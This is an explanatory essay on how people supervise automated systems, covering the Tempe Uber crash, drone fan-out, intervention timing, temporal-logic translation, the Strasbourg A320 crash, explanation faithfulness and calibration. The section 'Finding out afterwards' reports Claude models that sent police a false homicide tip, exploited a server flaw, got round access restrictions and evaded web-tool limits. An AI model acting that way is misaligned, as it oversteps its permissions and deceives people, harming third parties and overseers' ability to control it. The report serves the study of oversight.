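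A supervisor needs situation awareness while she waits. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels, which Liang and colleagues use to explain slow take-overs. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant things, level 2 is understanding what they mean together, and level 3 is projecting what will happen next. The drone commander is at level 1 when she sees branches on the video, at level 2 when she realises that the drone is descending toward them, and at level 3 when she expects a collision in five seconds. An alarm gives her level 1 at best. A supervisor who has been watching already has most of the other two levels, but one who looks up from something else must reach them within the intervention window.

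It is hard to keep watching a machine that rarely fails. Suppose a machine goes wrong once in 1,000 hours and its supervisor checks it once a minute. She makes 60,000 checks for each one that finds a problem. Skipping a check almost never has consequences, so she comes to believe from experience that skipping is safe.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. Skills fade without use, so people take over when the work is most difficult, with little recent practice. More reliable machines make this worse because they give people fewer chances to practise. In the driving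 studies, drivers took over faster the second time, which fits this argument, although they may have been faster because they expected another request.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, had one operator behind the wheel. Uber's procedures required her to monitor the road and the system, with her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake.

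The table is based on *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down toward the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
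| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as "other" and predicts that she will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts either no movement or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the bicycle will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
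| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| about 1.0 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the operator has taken over | Steers left |
| 0 | Hits the woman at 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

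The system had data on the woman for 5.6 seconds but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when it calculated that she was fully in the car's path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road.

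The car's speed gives an estimate of how much time the operator had. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a stopping distance that it would cover in *v*/2*a* seconds without braking. At 44 mph, with the braking that Tempe police judged possible on that road, this is 1.1 seconds. To stop short of the woman, the operator had to be braking by 1.1 seconds before impact. If she needed the average 2.72 seconds to respond, she had to see the danger at least 3.8 seconds before impact. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and up again 1 second before it, so she was looking down for nearly all the time she had.

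The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The woman appears on the car's video only about 2 seconds before impact, which would have been too late for an average response. But investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably further than the video suggests.

Nineteen minutes before the crash, the operator had taken control three seconds after the car signalled that the automation was disengaging. In the crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in the one-second suppression of braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over, but no sound alerted her. If the system still could not avoid the collision within its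 braking limit after that second, it would not brake hard even to reduce the impact. The design thus relied on the operator to notice, without an alert, emergencies that the automation had failed to handle.

The Volvo's factory-fitted warning and emergency braking could have helped, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked automatically 1.4 seconds before. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations, mostly by giving the woman time to move out of the car's path, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The warning alone would have left the operator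 about 1.4 seconds to start a full stop, half the average take-over time.

The operator's attention had lapsed long before the last six seconds. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the console, where she had put her phone. Her longest such glance lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB named her distraction by the phone as the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of "automation complacency". It also found that Uber had not recognised that risk or supervised its operators effectively. The NTSB does not assign legal blame. Banning phones would remove one distraction, but operators would still find it hard to keep watching an uneventful road.

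### How many machines one person can watch

The operator in Tempe had one car to supervise. To estimate how many machines a person can handle, robotics researchers use two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to get it going again. The estimate, which they call fan-out, is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

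Suppose a search drone works alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the commander's time. While it works alone, she can attend to six others, so she can handle seven drones in all. This assumes she can start on each drone immediately. If she first spends 20 seconds waiting for its video and recalling what it was doing, each interaction takes 40 seconds, and the number of drones she can handle, called the fan-out, drops to 120/40 + 1 = 4.

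Both answers assume that she is busy every second and that the drones need her one after another at even intervals. If the intervals and the interaction lengths vary at random around their averages, many requests arrive while she is busy with another drone. A standard queueing calculation puts the share at almost three quarters for seven drones with interactions averaging 20 seconds, and almost two thirds for four drones with interactions averaging 40 seconds.

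The formula fails completely when machines need help at the same moment, which often happens when they share weather, software or a map. Suppose a gust pushes all seven drones toward the trees, and each has an intervention window of 30 seconds. If the commander needs 20 seconds to help each drone, she saves only one, because she would finish with the second after 40 seconds. The number she can save is the window divided by the interaction time, rounded down. Neglect time, which made the fan-out look large, doesn't affect this number. If each drone could hover safely for 140 seconds, she could reach all seven. So when machines fail simultaneously, the ability to wait safely is worth more than seldom needing help.

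### When to step in

A supervisor who notices a problem may do better to wait, because machines often recover by themselves. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested how experience affects that choice. In the study, 27 people supervised a tracked robot as it explored four simulated tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of AI or robotics, and five had substantial experience. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw it get stuck in the same places. Participants could intervene once in each tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to.

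Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stalled or was close to a wall, while more experienced people gave the robot time to free itself. Jiang and colleagues compared everyone's timing with a reference time the tunnels' designers had set, ten seconds after the robot became stuck at the planned point of failure. The experienced groups intervened closer to that time.

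The reference time favors later interventions. That is reasonable for a robot that loses only time while it is stuck, but the same patience would cause a crash with a drone five seconds from the branches. The limit of one intervention also gave people who understood the robot a reason to save theirs. The choice of tunnel affected the timing more than expertise did, which suggests that supervisors need to learn which situations a particular machine recovers from, not just a general habit of waiting.

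People may not agree on when to interrupt an AI agent. For *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) gave three trained annotators the record of a coding agent that took 56 actions to fix a bug. Using the same written criteria, they marked each action where someone should have told the agent to pause, reconsider its approach or clarify what it was unsure of. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. Exactly two annotators flagged the same action in only six cases, and all three never did. Their agreement was 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One annotator had at first flagged 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again with clearer instructions.

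This was a single run with three annotators, and the scoring was strict, since two people who flagged neighbouring actions for the same reason counted as disagreeing. The agent also eventually fixed the bug, so there was no approaching disaster for the annotators to recognise. People would surely agree more often about a car heading for a pedestrian. But in many agent failures, as in this run, the agent gradually loses direction and there is no obvious last moment to step in. Companies that train an automatic alarm on one person's judgement of such cases may end up with an alarm that reflects that person's taste. Modgil also tried language models as judges. The smallest never called for an interruption, and the larger ones matched the main annotator poorly. That is weak evidence that the larger models judge badly, because the other annotators did not match her well either.

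### Finding out afterwards

Often nobody watches an agent as it acts, and supervisors only read the logs later. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police tip form. The model submitted a false tip saying it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

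Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police did not know about the tip until the company told them in October. They then found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

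The submission could have been prevented only within moments, and nobody was supervising it then. There was more time to prevent its consequences, up until a detective acted on the tip. A reviewer who read the log the next morning could have asked the police to discard the tip. After 72 days, only the spam filter had kept the false tip from being investigated. Reviewing logs can therefore work as supervision for actions whose harm develops slowly, provided that the review happens before the harm does.

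Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of incident from its tests and internal work. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of their own web tool. Anthropic judges that the real-world effects were minimal. As a safeguard that applies before a model acts, it has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

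Problems surface late partly because there are so many logs to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which models had broken into outside systems. An automatic first pass selected 9.2 million of them for closer reading. At one minute each, those would take one person more than 75 years of full-time work, so Claude read them. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed a set in which the models also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found that set in August, and it contained an incident from January.

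### What an interface must offer

A supervisor who still has time to act needs a way to step in, and better logs do not help with that. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) sets out what an interface needs for people to step in successfully. Herrmann uses "intervention" for a temporary change after which the automation resumes, unlike an emergency stop. For example, some lorry drivers switch off their emergency braking assistant near motorway entrances, where merging cars trigger it needlessly, and then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the assistant for a set time would avoid this.

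The table compares his main requirements with the car in Tempe.

| What the interface should offer | The car in Tempe |
|---|---|
| Information for deciding whether and how to intervene | A tablet showed the route and the car's movement; no alert came when the emergency began |
| A clear indication of who is in control | A sound announced when the automation was disengaging |
| Controls that are quick to reach and use | Steering, braking, accelerating or pressing down a knob gave the operator control at once |
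| A quick way to end the intervention and undo its effects | The operator could re-engage the automation in two steps |
| A record of interventions for later improvement | The tablet prompted the operator to mark how critical each take-over was |

The car met most of the requirements that apply once someone has decided to act. But it failed to give her the information she needed before that point, and better controls could not have made up for that.

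Herrmann also wants supervisors to have a choice of interventions, which he ranks by mental effort. In his example of a self-parking car, the easiest is pausing the car while a group of children walks past. Taking over the steering is harder, and changing the distance at which the car turns away from an obstacle is harder still. The most demanding are experimenting, making changes that take effect later, and changing several connected processes at once. The ranking comes from a theory of how people plan their actions, and Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet derived such requirements empirically or built a complete interface of this kind. But the ranking fits the timing evidence. A supervisor with a few seconds can realistically only pause the system or take over, while a rescue crew with several minutes can correct the boat's arrival time and let the drone replan.

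Some interventions should become unnecessary. If drivers suspend the braking assistant at every motorway entrance, Herrmann recommends that its makers change how it behaves there, because a correction people make every day should be built into the machine's settings.

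## How people and machines misread each other's terms

A supervisor can have a clear display, a good stop button and plenty of time, and still intervene wrongly because a word or number has a different meaning in the software than she assumes. A drone commander thinks in goals, places and reasons. She wants to find a missing boy, suspects he is at the bend below the bridge, and wants the drones away from the crowd because a rotor could injure someone. The software computes with states such as "searching" and "tracking", and with coordinates, costs and thresholds. Translating her instructions into the machine's terms loses information, and so does translating its alerts into hers.

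Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned systems and concluded that the displays of the time already served operators' tasks poorly. They expected the problem to grow as the job shifted from watching vehicles and sensors to following goals, tasks and the state of the mission. The specialists were partly guessing about a job that did not yet exist, but a commander using four drones to search for a missing boy has roughly that job.

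### From an instruction to a rule

Suppose the commander tells a drone to "search the riverbank but stay clear of people". Before the drone can fly, a programmer or a program has to define those words in numbers. The values below are invented.

| Step | What the machine works with | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the place | An area on the map between the water and the footpath | Whether she also meant the shallows |
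| Define the terms | "People" are objects that the vision model labels "person" with a score above 0.6; "clear" means at least 10 metres away | People the model misses, and the reason for keeping away |
| Plan the route | Waypoints along parallel lines 15 metres apart | Her hunch that a body would catch on the fallen tree |
| Compare routes | A cost for each route | The difference between a preference and a ban |

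The last step is easy to overlook. Suppose the planner minimises

cost = *T* + 5*s*,

where *T* is the flight time in seconds and *s* is the number of seconds the drone spends within 10 metres of a person. A shortcut over a family having a picnic saves 60 seconds of flying and spends 10 seconds too close. It adds 50 to the cost and takes off 60, so the planner chooses it. The commander stated a prohibition, and the cost function turned it into a price.

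Temporal logic can preserve the prohibition. It is a formal language for stating what must be true at some moment, at every moment, or until something else happens. A planner can then search for a route that satisfies the whole statement. For a ten-minute flight, the instruction might become

eventually[0, 600] (the drone is over the bank) AND always[0, 600] (*d* ≥ 10),

where the brackets give the time limits in seconds and *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest detected person. This looks like a fair translation. But a drone satisfies it by crossing one corner of the bank for a second and then hovering over an empty car park for the rest of the ten minutes. The commander meant "search" as covering the ground, and the rule requires only that the drone be there once.

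Scoring the flight doesn't reveal the problem either. Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, use a version of temporal logic that also measures by how much a flight satisfies a rule. The score is the smallest margin at any moment for "always", the largest for "eventually", and the lower of the two scores for two conditions joined by "and". If the drone gets 3 metres inside the edge of the bank and never comes closer than 12 metres to anyone, 2 more than required, the score is min(3, 2) = 2. Any score above zero counts as satisfying the rule, so the flight passes even though it is useless.

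A better rule would divide the bank into, say, 40 cells and require the drone to visit each of them. That would fix the coverage but not the distance requirement. The distance *d* counts only people the vision model has detected, so the rule doesn't protect someone hidden under the trees. It also applies to the missing boy. Once the drone detects him, it can't go within ten metres of him, even to drop a flotation device. Anyone who knew why the commander wanted distance would see that she meant distance from bystanders, but the formula doesn't include her reason.

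Published translations leave similar gaps. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, render "visit street 5, then house 4" as

eventually (street 5 AND eventually house 4).

A robot that goes to house 4 first, then to street 5, then back to house 4 satisfies this. Whether that matters depends on why the user wanted that order. Another of their examples is an instruction to visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2. If the robot enters the parking lot, a supervisor can see immediately that it has broken the rule. If it sits still for an hour, she can't tell whether it will break the rule, because "eventually" sets no deadline and the robot could still visit street 5 later. Rules meant for supervision therefore need deadlines, even if the person giving the instruction didn't think to mention one.

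### From a machine state to a message

The software also has to turn numbers into something a person can read at a glance. Suppose the vision model scores part of a video frame 0.72 for "person". This is above the threshold of 0.6, so the drone switches from searching to tracking, and the screen shows "Person detected". The commander reads this as a statement about the river, but the software has established only that a score passed a threshold.

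A message can be entirely true and still mislead. Suppose the screen shows "Search complete, no persons detected". In the software's terms, the drone has reached its last waypoint and no frame has scored above 0.6. The commander takes it to mean that nobody is there and sends the boat downstream. But rain blurred the pictures in nine of the 40 cells, and one frame near the fallen tree scored 0.58. "Flew all 40 cells, poor pictures in 9" would be just as short and would show her where to look again. (How to put the score itself into words or numbers is a problem of its own.)

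One remedy is to tell the commander more, but too much information can be hard to follow. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang first showed recordings of simulated missions to 26 students who knew drones. When several events happened at once, 83 percent of the students could not understand or check all of them. So the researchers shortened the explanations. A label beside each drone's icon named the event and the drone's response, such as mist and flying lower, and a larger box with details and video frames appeared only when the drone's confidence was low.

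They then tested the new design on 78 crowd workers without drone experience, who watched one video each, and seven people with experience, who watched all five. Each video lasted about 90 seconds and stopped after a drone's explanation of its behaviour. In some videos the drone's report was false. The viewers then described what was going on.

When two drones reacted at once, 64 percent of the crowd workers understood both events when they saw only the short labels, compared with 48 percent when they saw the detailed boxes. In the detailed version, only 25 percent noticed that one drone had switched from searching to tracking, arguably the most important fact on the screen. People usually caught one event and missed the other. About 20 percent checked the video from both drones, whereas more than 80 percent checked the video when only one drone reacted.

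The difference between 64 and 48 percent is only suggestive, because different people watched each version and each video had fewer than 16 viewers on average. Reported workload hardly differed, with medians of 86 for the short labels and 84.5 for the detailed boxes. If these results hold up, designers will have to test what supervisors understood, because asking them how busy they feel won't show whether a display explains too much.

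False reports caused more trouble than long ones. In one video, a single drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it. Five of the seven experienced viewers agreed that there was a person. Nothing else competed for their attention, and most of the crowd workers who saw the same video looked at the drone's footage or wanted to. These workers also complained far more often than viewers of the other videos that they could not make out the objects in the footage. This suggests that the picture was unclear and that people relied on the word "person" to interpret it.

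Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment shows that explanations didn't protect people from the drones' mistakes. It can't establish their conclusion that explanations made people more inclined to accept those mistakes, because every video contained some explanation. The experiment also reveals a weakness in the rule of giving details only when confidence is low, which is that people get the least evidence for checking a confident mistake. In one of the two-drone videos, a drone reported mist that wasn't there, and because its confidence was high, viewers got only the short label.

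The researchers advise putting the most dangerous or doubtful decisions first and giving people something to check, such as the video frame. They also suggest at most four pieces of information per explanation, because viewers could correctly report about four details however many events occurred. That number comes from short recordings that viewers could not interact with, so it is a starting point at best. One kind of message worked well because it made clear which action was needed and left nothing to interpret. When a drone had a mechanical failure and a blinking icon showed that it needed manual control, six of the seven experienced viewers understood and said they would take over.

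### One input, two meanings

A mode is a setting that changes what a machine does with the same input. Mode confusion happens when someone acts as though a machine is in one mode when it is in another. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied it in airline cockpits in the 1990s, where autopilots had many modes and could switch between some of them without a command from the pilot. The drone commander makes the same kind of error when he assumes a silent drone is waiting, after it has gained permission to act alone.

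A crash near Strasbourg is the standard example, though its cause is less certain than people often assume. On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching the city in darkness and cloud, with the autopilot engaged. It flew into a mountain, and 87 of the 96 people on board died.

The pilots had planned to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot could take a descent command as either an angle in degrees or a vertical speed in feet per minute. Both modes used the same knob and small window. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the window would show "-3.3" for an angle of 3.3 degrees and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

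The two commands lead to very different flights. An aircraft moving at 145 knots covers about 14,700 feet per minute, so a descent at 3.3 degrees gives

14,700 × tan 3.3° ≈ 850 feet per minute.

The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives the normal descent rate as approximately 800 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast. If the pilots entered the wrong command, the autopilot carried it out as entered.

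The commission found that several features of the controls made such an error easy. The digits in the window were three times as large as the letters that showed the mode. The button for changing mode sat in the middle of the panel, away from the knob, and an identical button next to the knob switched the altitude display to metres. The crew could check most of their settings on the main flight display, but not the descent value they had selected.

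The pilots had time to notice the problem, since the autopilot began the descent 59 seconds before impact. For roughly the last 40 seconds, the vertical-speed reading should have been amber, the colour for an abnormal value. With 28 seconds left, the captain extended the airbrakes. He had evidently seen that the aircraft was going too fast, but he corrected the speed without looking for the cause. The commission thought he was probably almost certain that the autopilot was doing what he had asked. Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway, and both were new to the aircraft, with 162 and 61 hours on the type. Air Inter had not fitted it with a ground-proximity warning system.

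As for why the descent was so steep, the commission stated that it could not establish the reason with certainty. It considered two explanations "quite probable":

- **Wrong mode:** the pilots believed the autopilot was in angle mode, because they had forgotten to change it or had pressed the wrong button.
- **Wrong number:** the captain knew it was in vertical-speed mode but dialled "33" from memory, because 3.3 was the figure from the briefing.

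The commission thought a fault in the control panel much less likely but could not rule one out. The FAA's account overstates what the French investigators wrote when it calls the mode error "highly probable". Strictly speaking, only the first explanation is mode confusion, because in the second the captain knows the mode but enters a number without thinking about its unit.

Both explanations call for the same fix. In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, the commission asked for the window to show values unambiguously in their usual units and for the selected descent value to appear on the main flight display. Airbus later added two zeros to the vertical speed shown in the window, so "-33" became "-3300", which is hard to mistake for an angle. The fix was worth making even if something else caused this crash. From reported incidents, the commission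 estimated that crews made such errors without noticing for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours. A320s had flown 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, which implies about fourteen cases.

### Language models as translators

Language models can now do much of the translating between people and machines, in both directions. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys this work. Models can turn people's ordinary sentences into constraints, costs and formal rules. One system takes a remark like "I have back pain today" and works out numerical costs for the tasks that a person shares with a robot. This is more convenient than filling in a form, but the person never gave a number. If the model triples the cost of carrying a box, that figure is a guess, and she may not know it exists. The survey describes much of the work on explanation and collaboration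 as preliminary, and finds that researchers have barely studied what a model should do when a user's wishes conflict.

Translation accuracy depends partly on training. Ping and colleagues trained a language model on instructions paired with step-by-step reasoning and the correct formulas, then refined it by reinforcement learning. The model was smaller than a conventional translation model but translated more accurately. They counted a translation as correct only if it exactly matched the expected formula, which is a strict test because two formulas can look different and mean the same thing. But even rare errors add up over a mission. If a translator gets 95 percent of instructions right and its errors are independent, a mission with ten instructions has about a 40 percent chance of at least one mistake.

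Other researchers have made smaller models more reliable by limiting what they can produce. *LTLGuard* (2026) gives small, locally run models retrieved examples of similar translations and uses a grammar to block malformed formulas. Variants that used both the examples and the grammar tended to improve semantic accuracy the most. Schön and colleagues' translator answers a series of multiple-choice questions about the instruction instead of generating text. The questions include whether the instruction names a place to avoid and, if so, which one. A fixed program then assembles the formula from the answers. In a test with instructions for a mine rover, the translator made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate fine-tuned language model they tried, and used about a tenth of the running time and energy. It is small enough to run on a robot without a network connection, which matters on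 a river with poor reception.

This translator always produces a well-formed formula, even when an instruction doesn't fit any combination of the available answers. In that case, the robot receives a valid formula for a different task, with no malformed output to reveal the mistake. Schön and colleagues also designed the translator to work without asking the user for clarification, which suits a robot that must act at once. But because the method gives a probability for each answer, a designer could have the robot ask when two answers are nearly equally likely and it has a few seconds to spare.

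High scores on standard tests can hide another kind of mistake. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports near-perfect results for leading translators on existing benchmarks, but those benchmarks check only the logic, not whether a system connects the terms to the right things in a new environment. A translator can turn "never cross the footbridge" into a logically correct formula about "footbridge" and get full marks, even if the map shows two footbridges and the planner picks the wrong one. The paper's new benchmark includes sample sequences of events for checking what a formula allows.

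Commanders could use the same idea, because few of them will ever read temporal logic. Having the language model translate the formula back into English is a weak check, since the model may repeat its misreading in both directions. A better check is to have the planner show the flight that satisfies the rule with the least effort. For the riverbank, the drone would clip one corner and then hover over the car park, and a commander would see the mistake at once. This won't catch every error, but it shows the rule as a flight on a map, which commanders are good at judging.

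A language model may also change the instruction after translating it. When no route satisfies every condition, the system built by Ping and colleagues finds the conditions that clash, and a model chooses whether to loosen a time limit or another requirement of the task, but never a safety condition. A model is useful here because the smallest change to the formula may be the wrong one for the user. Suppose a drone must drop a float within two metres of a swimmer in 90 seconds, and no route allows it. Extending the limit to 100 seconds may be harmless, while dropping the float eight metres away may put it out of the swimmer's reach. But the model is inferring what the commander cares about, and unless the screen shows her which condition changed, she won't know how the drone's instructions differ from the ones she gave.

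### Explanations that do not match the cause

Language models are most persuasive when they turn a machine's logs and plans into explanations people can read. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which models looked for anomalies in system logs and explained them. Six experts, each with more than ten years of experience, rated the explanations 4.42 out of 5 for usefulness and readability. But the models' average F1 score for finding the anomalies was 0.412. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real anomalies found. If the two shares were equal, the models would have missed almost 59 percent of the anomalies, and the same percentage of their alarms would have been false.

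The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably detect more. The ratings also showed that experts can judge from the text alone whether an explanation is clear, but not whether it is correct, and this is less likely to change with newer models. A supervisor who has only a few seconds is even less able to judge correctness than those experts were.

An explanation is faithful if it gives the real cause of the action. Suppose a drone turns back because its battery has fallen below 25 percent, and the log also records that rain began a minute earlier. A language model reads the log and writes, "The drone is returning because rain has reduced visibility." The rain may well have reduced visibility, but it did not cause the return. The commander waits for the rain to stop and sends the drone out again on a low battery, and it crashes into a river. The message "battery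 24%, returning" would have been less pleasant to read, but it would have prevented the crash.

One way to test faithfulness is to remove the supposed cause and see whether the action changes. In a simulator, an engineer can repeat the flight without rain. If the drone still turns back, the rain did not make the difference. She can then restore the rain and set the battery to 80 percent, and if the drone now carries on, she has found the cause. The test can mislead when either the heavy rain or the low battery alone would have sent the drone home. Removing only one then changes nothing, and she would have to remove both to discover this.

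A simpler safeguard is available for a drone with explicit rules. The software can record which condition triggered the change of state, and the language model can reword that record instead of inferring a cause. The original reading should stay on the screen beside the model's sentence. Li and colleagues similarly recommend giving models intermediate results from the running system, because many existing methods have the model explain a decision without those results.

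This safeguard is hard to apply to a machine whose decisions come from a neural network, because there may be no single condition to record. It is even harder to apply to an AI agent that explains its own actions, because the explanation is more text from the same model and can be fluent and relevant without describing what produced the action. A supervisor can still check the parts of the explanation that refer to the outside world. If a coding agent reports that it deleted a file because nothing used it, she can search the project for uses of that file to find out whether the deletion was safe, even if she never learns why the agent made it.

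## How uncertainty is measured, shown and acted on

A search drone may be unable to classify a half-hidden shape as a person or a log. This is the machine's uncertainty about the world, and a closer look at the shape can reduce it. The commander who reads "person, 0.72" on her screen doesn't know how often the drone is right when it reports that score. This is the supervisor's uncertainty about the machine, and a record of the drone's past results can reduce it. There is also the machine's uncertainty about the supervisor, who may not have seen the alert, may take a minute to answer, or may answer wrongly. The software can allow for her delays and mistakes only if somebody has measured them.

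### Chance and lack of knowledge

Uncertainty about the world has two sources, lack of knowledge and chance. Zhang, Yue and He (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, call the first epistemological and the second ontological. Better data, models or reasoning can in principle reduce a lack of knowledge, but chance remains even with complete information. In the software they study, which helps doctors interpret ultrasound scans of the heart, a missing blood-flow measurement is a lack of knowledge, while unavoidable noise in the ultrasound signal is chance.

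Suppose gusts hit a drone on 10 percent of its low flights. An engineer who estimates that rate from 100 flights has a standard error of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points. With 10,000 flights it falls to 0.3 points. The extra data have almost removed her uncertainty about how common gusts are, but the next flight still has a 10 percent chance of meeting one. In practice the line between the two sources depends on what the machine can measure, since a wind sensor upstream could turn some of that chance into a warning. The data also have to be of the right kind. Ten thousand more pictures taken in sunshine teach a vision model very little about rain.

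The distinction matters for supervision because a person can reduce only the uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, not the part that comes from chance. The commander may recognise the shape as a tree trunk she saw that morning, so it is worth asking her. She can't predict the next gust, so the drone does better to keep two metres further from the branches than to ask her about the wind.

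### What a confidence score is worth

A machine is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To check this, an engineer groups many past detections by confidence and counts how many in each group were correct. The table shows this check for 1,000 invented detections by a search drone.

| Average score | Detections | Actually a person | Share correct | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
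| 0.55 | 200 | 104 | 52% | 3 |
| 0.65 | 200 | 110 | 55% | 10 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 15 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 136 | 68% | 17 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 160 | 80% | 15 |

This drone's confidence scores are too high in every group, by 12 points on average. At a score of 0.95, the commander would expect one false alarm in 20, but she gets one in five. As long as conditions stay the same, the software can correct this by looking up the score in the table and showing 80 percent instead of 95.

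A detector can be well calibrated without being useful. Of the 1,000 detections, 630 were people, so a program that scored every detection at 63 percent would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help the commander choose where to send the boat. She needs calibrated scores that are also higher for people than for logs.

The correction fails when conditions change, and the score itself may give no sign of it. Suppose a heat camera gives each object a warmth reading *x*, and the software converts it to a score with a common formula,

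score = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(*x* − 3))).

In the training data, logs had readings around 2 and people around 4, which give scores of 0.12 and 0.88. On a hot afternoon, a sunlit rock has a reading of 6 and scores 0.998, higher than a typical person. The formula measures how far a reading lies on the "person" side of the boundary between logs and people, not whether it resembles anything in the training data, so the strangest objects can get the most confident scores. A separate check for readings outside the training range would catch this rock, but not a rock with a reading of 4.

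Real systems use more complicated formulas but have the same weakness. Zhang, Yue and He give the example of a model trained on adults that reports 95 percent confidence in a child's diagnosis, even though that figure no longer reflects the model's accuracy. People can also change what a system sees deliberately. According to the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the engineer Mary Cummings showed a workshop how a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a vision system read it as a speed-limit sign.

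### When a question is worth its cost

*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on dividing work between people and AI. It reports a common recommendation that the greater the uncertainty, the more reason there is to keep a person in the loop. Experienced people can often find a good-enough answer from rules of thumb and past cases when a program can't. But the review notes that uncertainty also makes people slower and less accurate, so a system that refers every uncertain decision to a person may get slow, poor answers.

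A better rule compares the two sides. The machine should ask if

(expected loss without an answer) − (expected loss with one) > *c* + *w* × *t*,

where *c* is the cost of taking up the supervisor's attention, *w* is the cost of each minute of waiting and *t* is the expected wait in minutes.

Suppose the drone can either descend to look at a shape or move on. Descending to look at a log wastes 3 minutes of search time, and moving on from a person is as bad as wasting 60. Asking the commander takes half a minute's worth of her attention and one minute of waiting, for a total of 1.5 minutes. If her answer is always right, asking removes the whole expected loss from choosing wrongly.

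| Chance that it is a person | Best action without asking | Expected loss, in minutes | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Move on | 0.6 | No |
| 5% | Descend | 2.85 | Yes |
| 10% | Descend | 2.7 | Yes |
| 60% | Descend | 1.2 | No |

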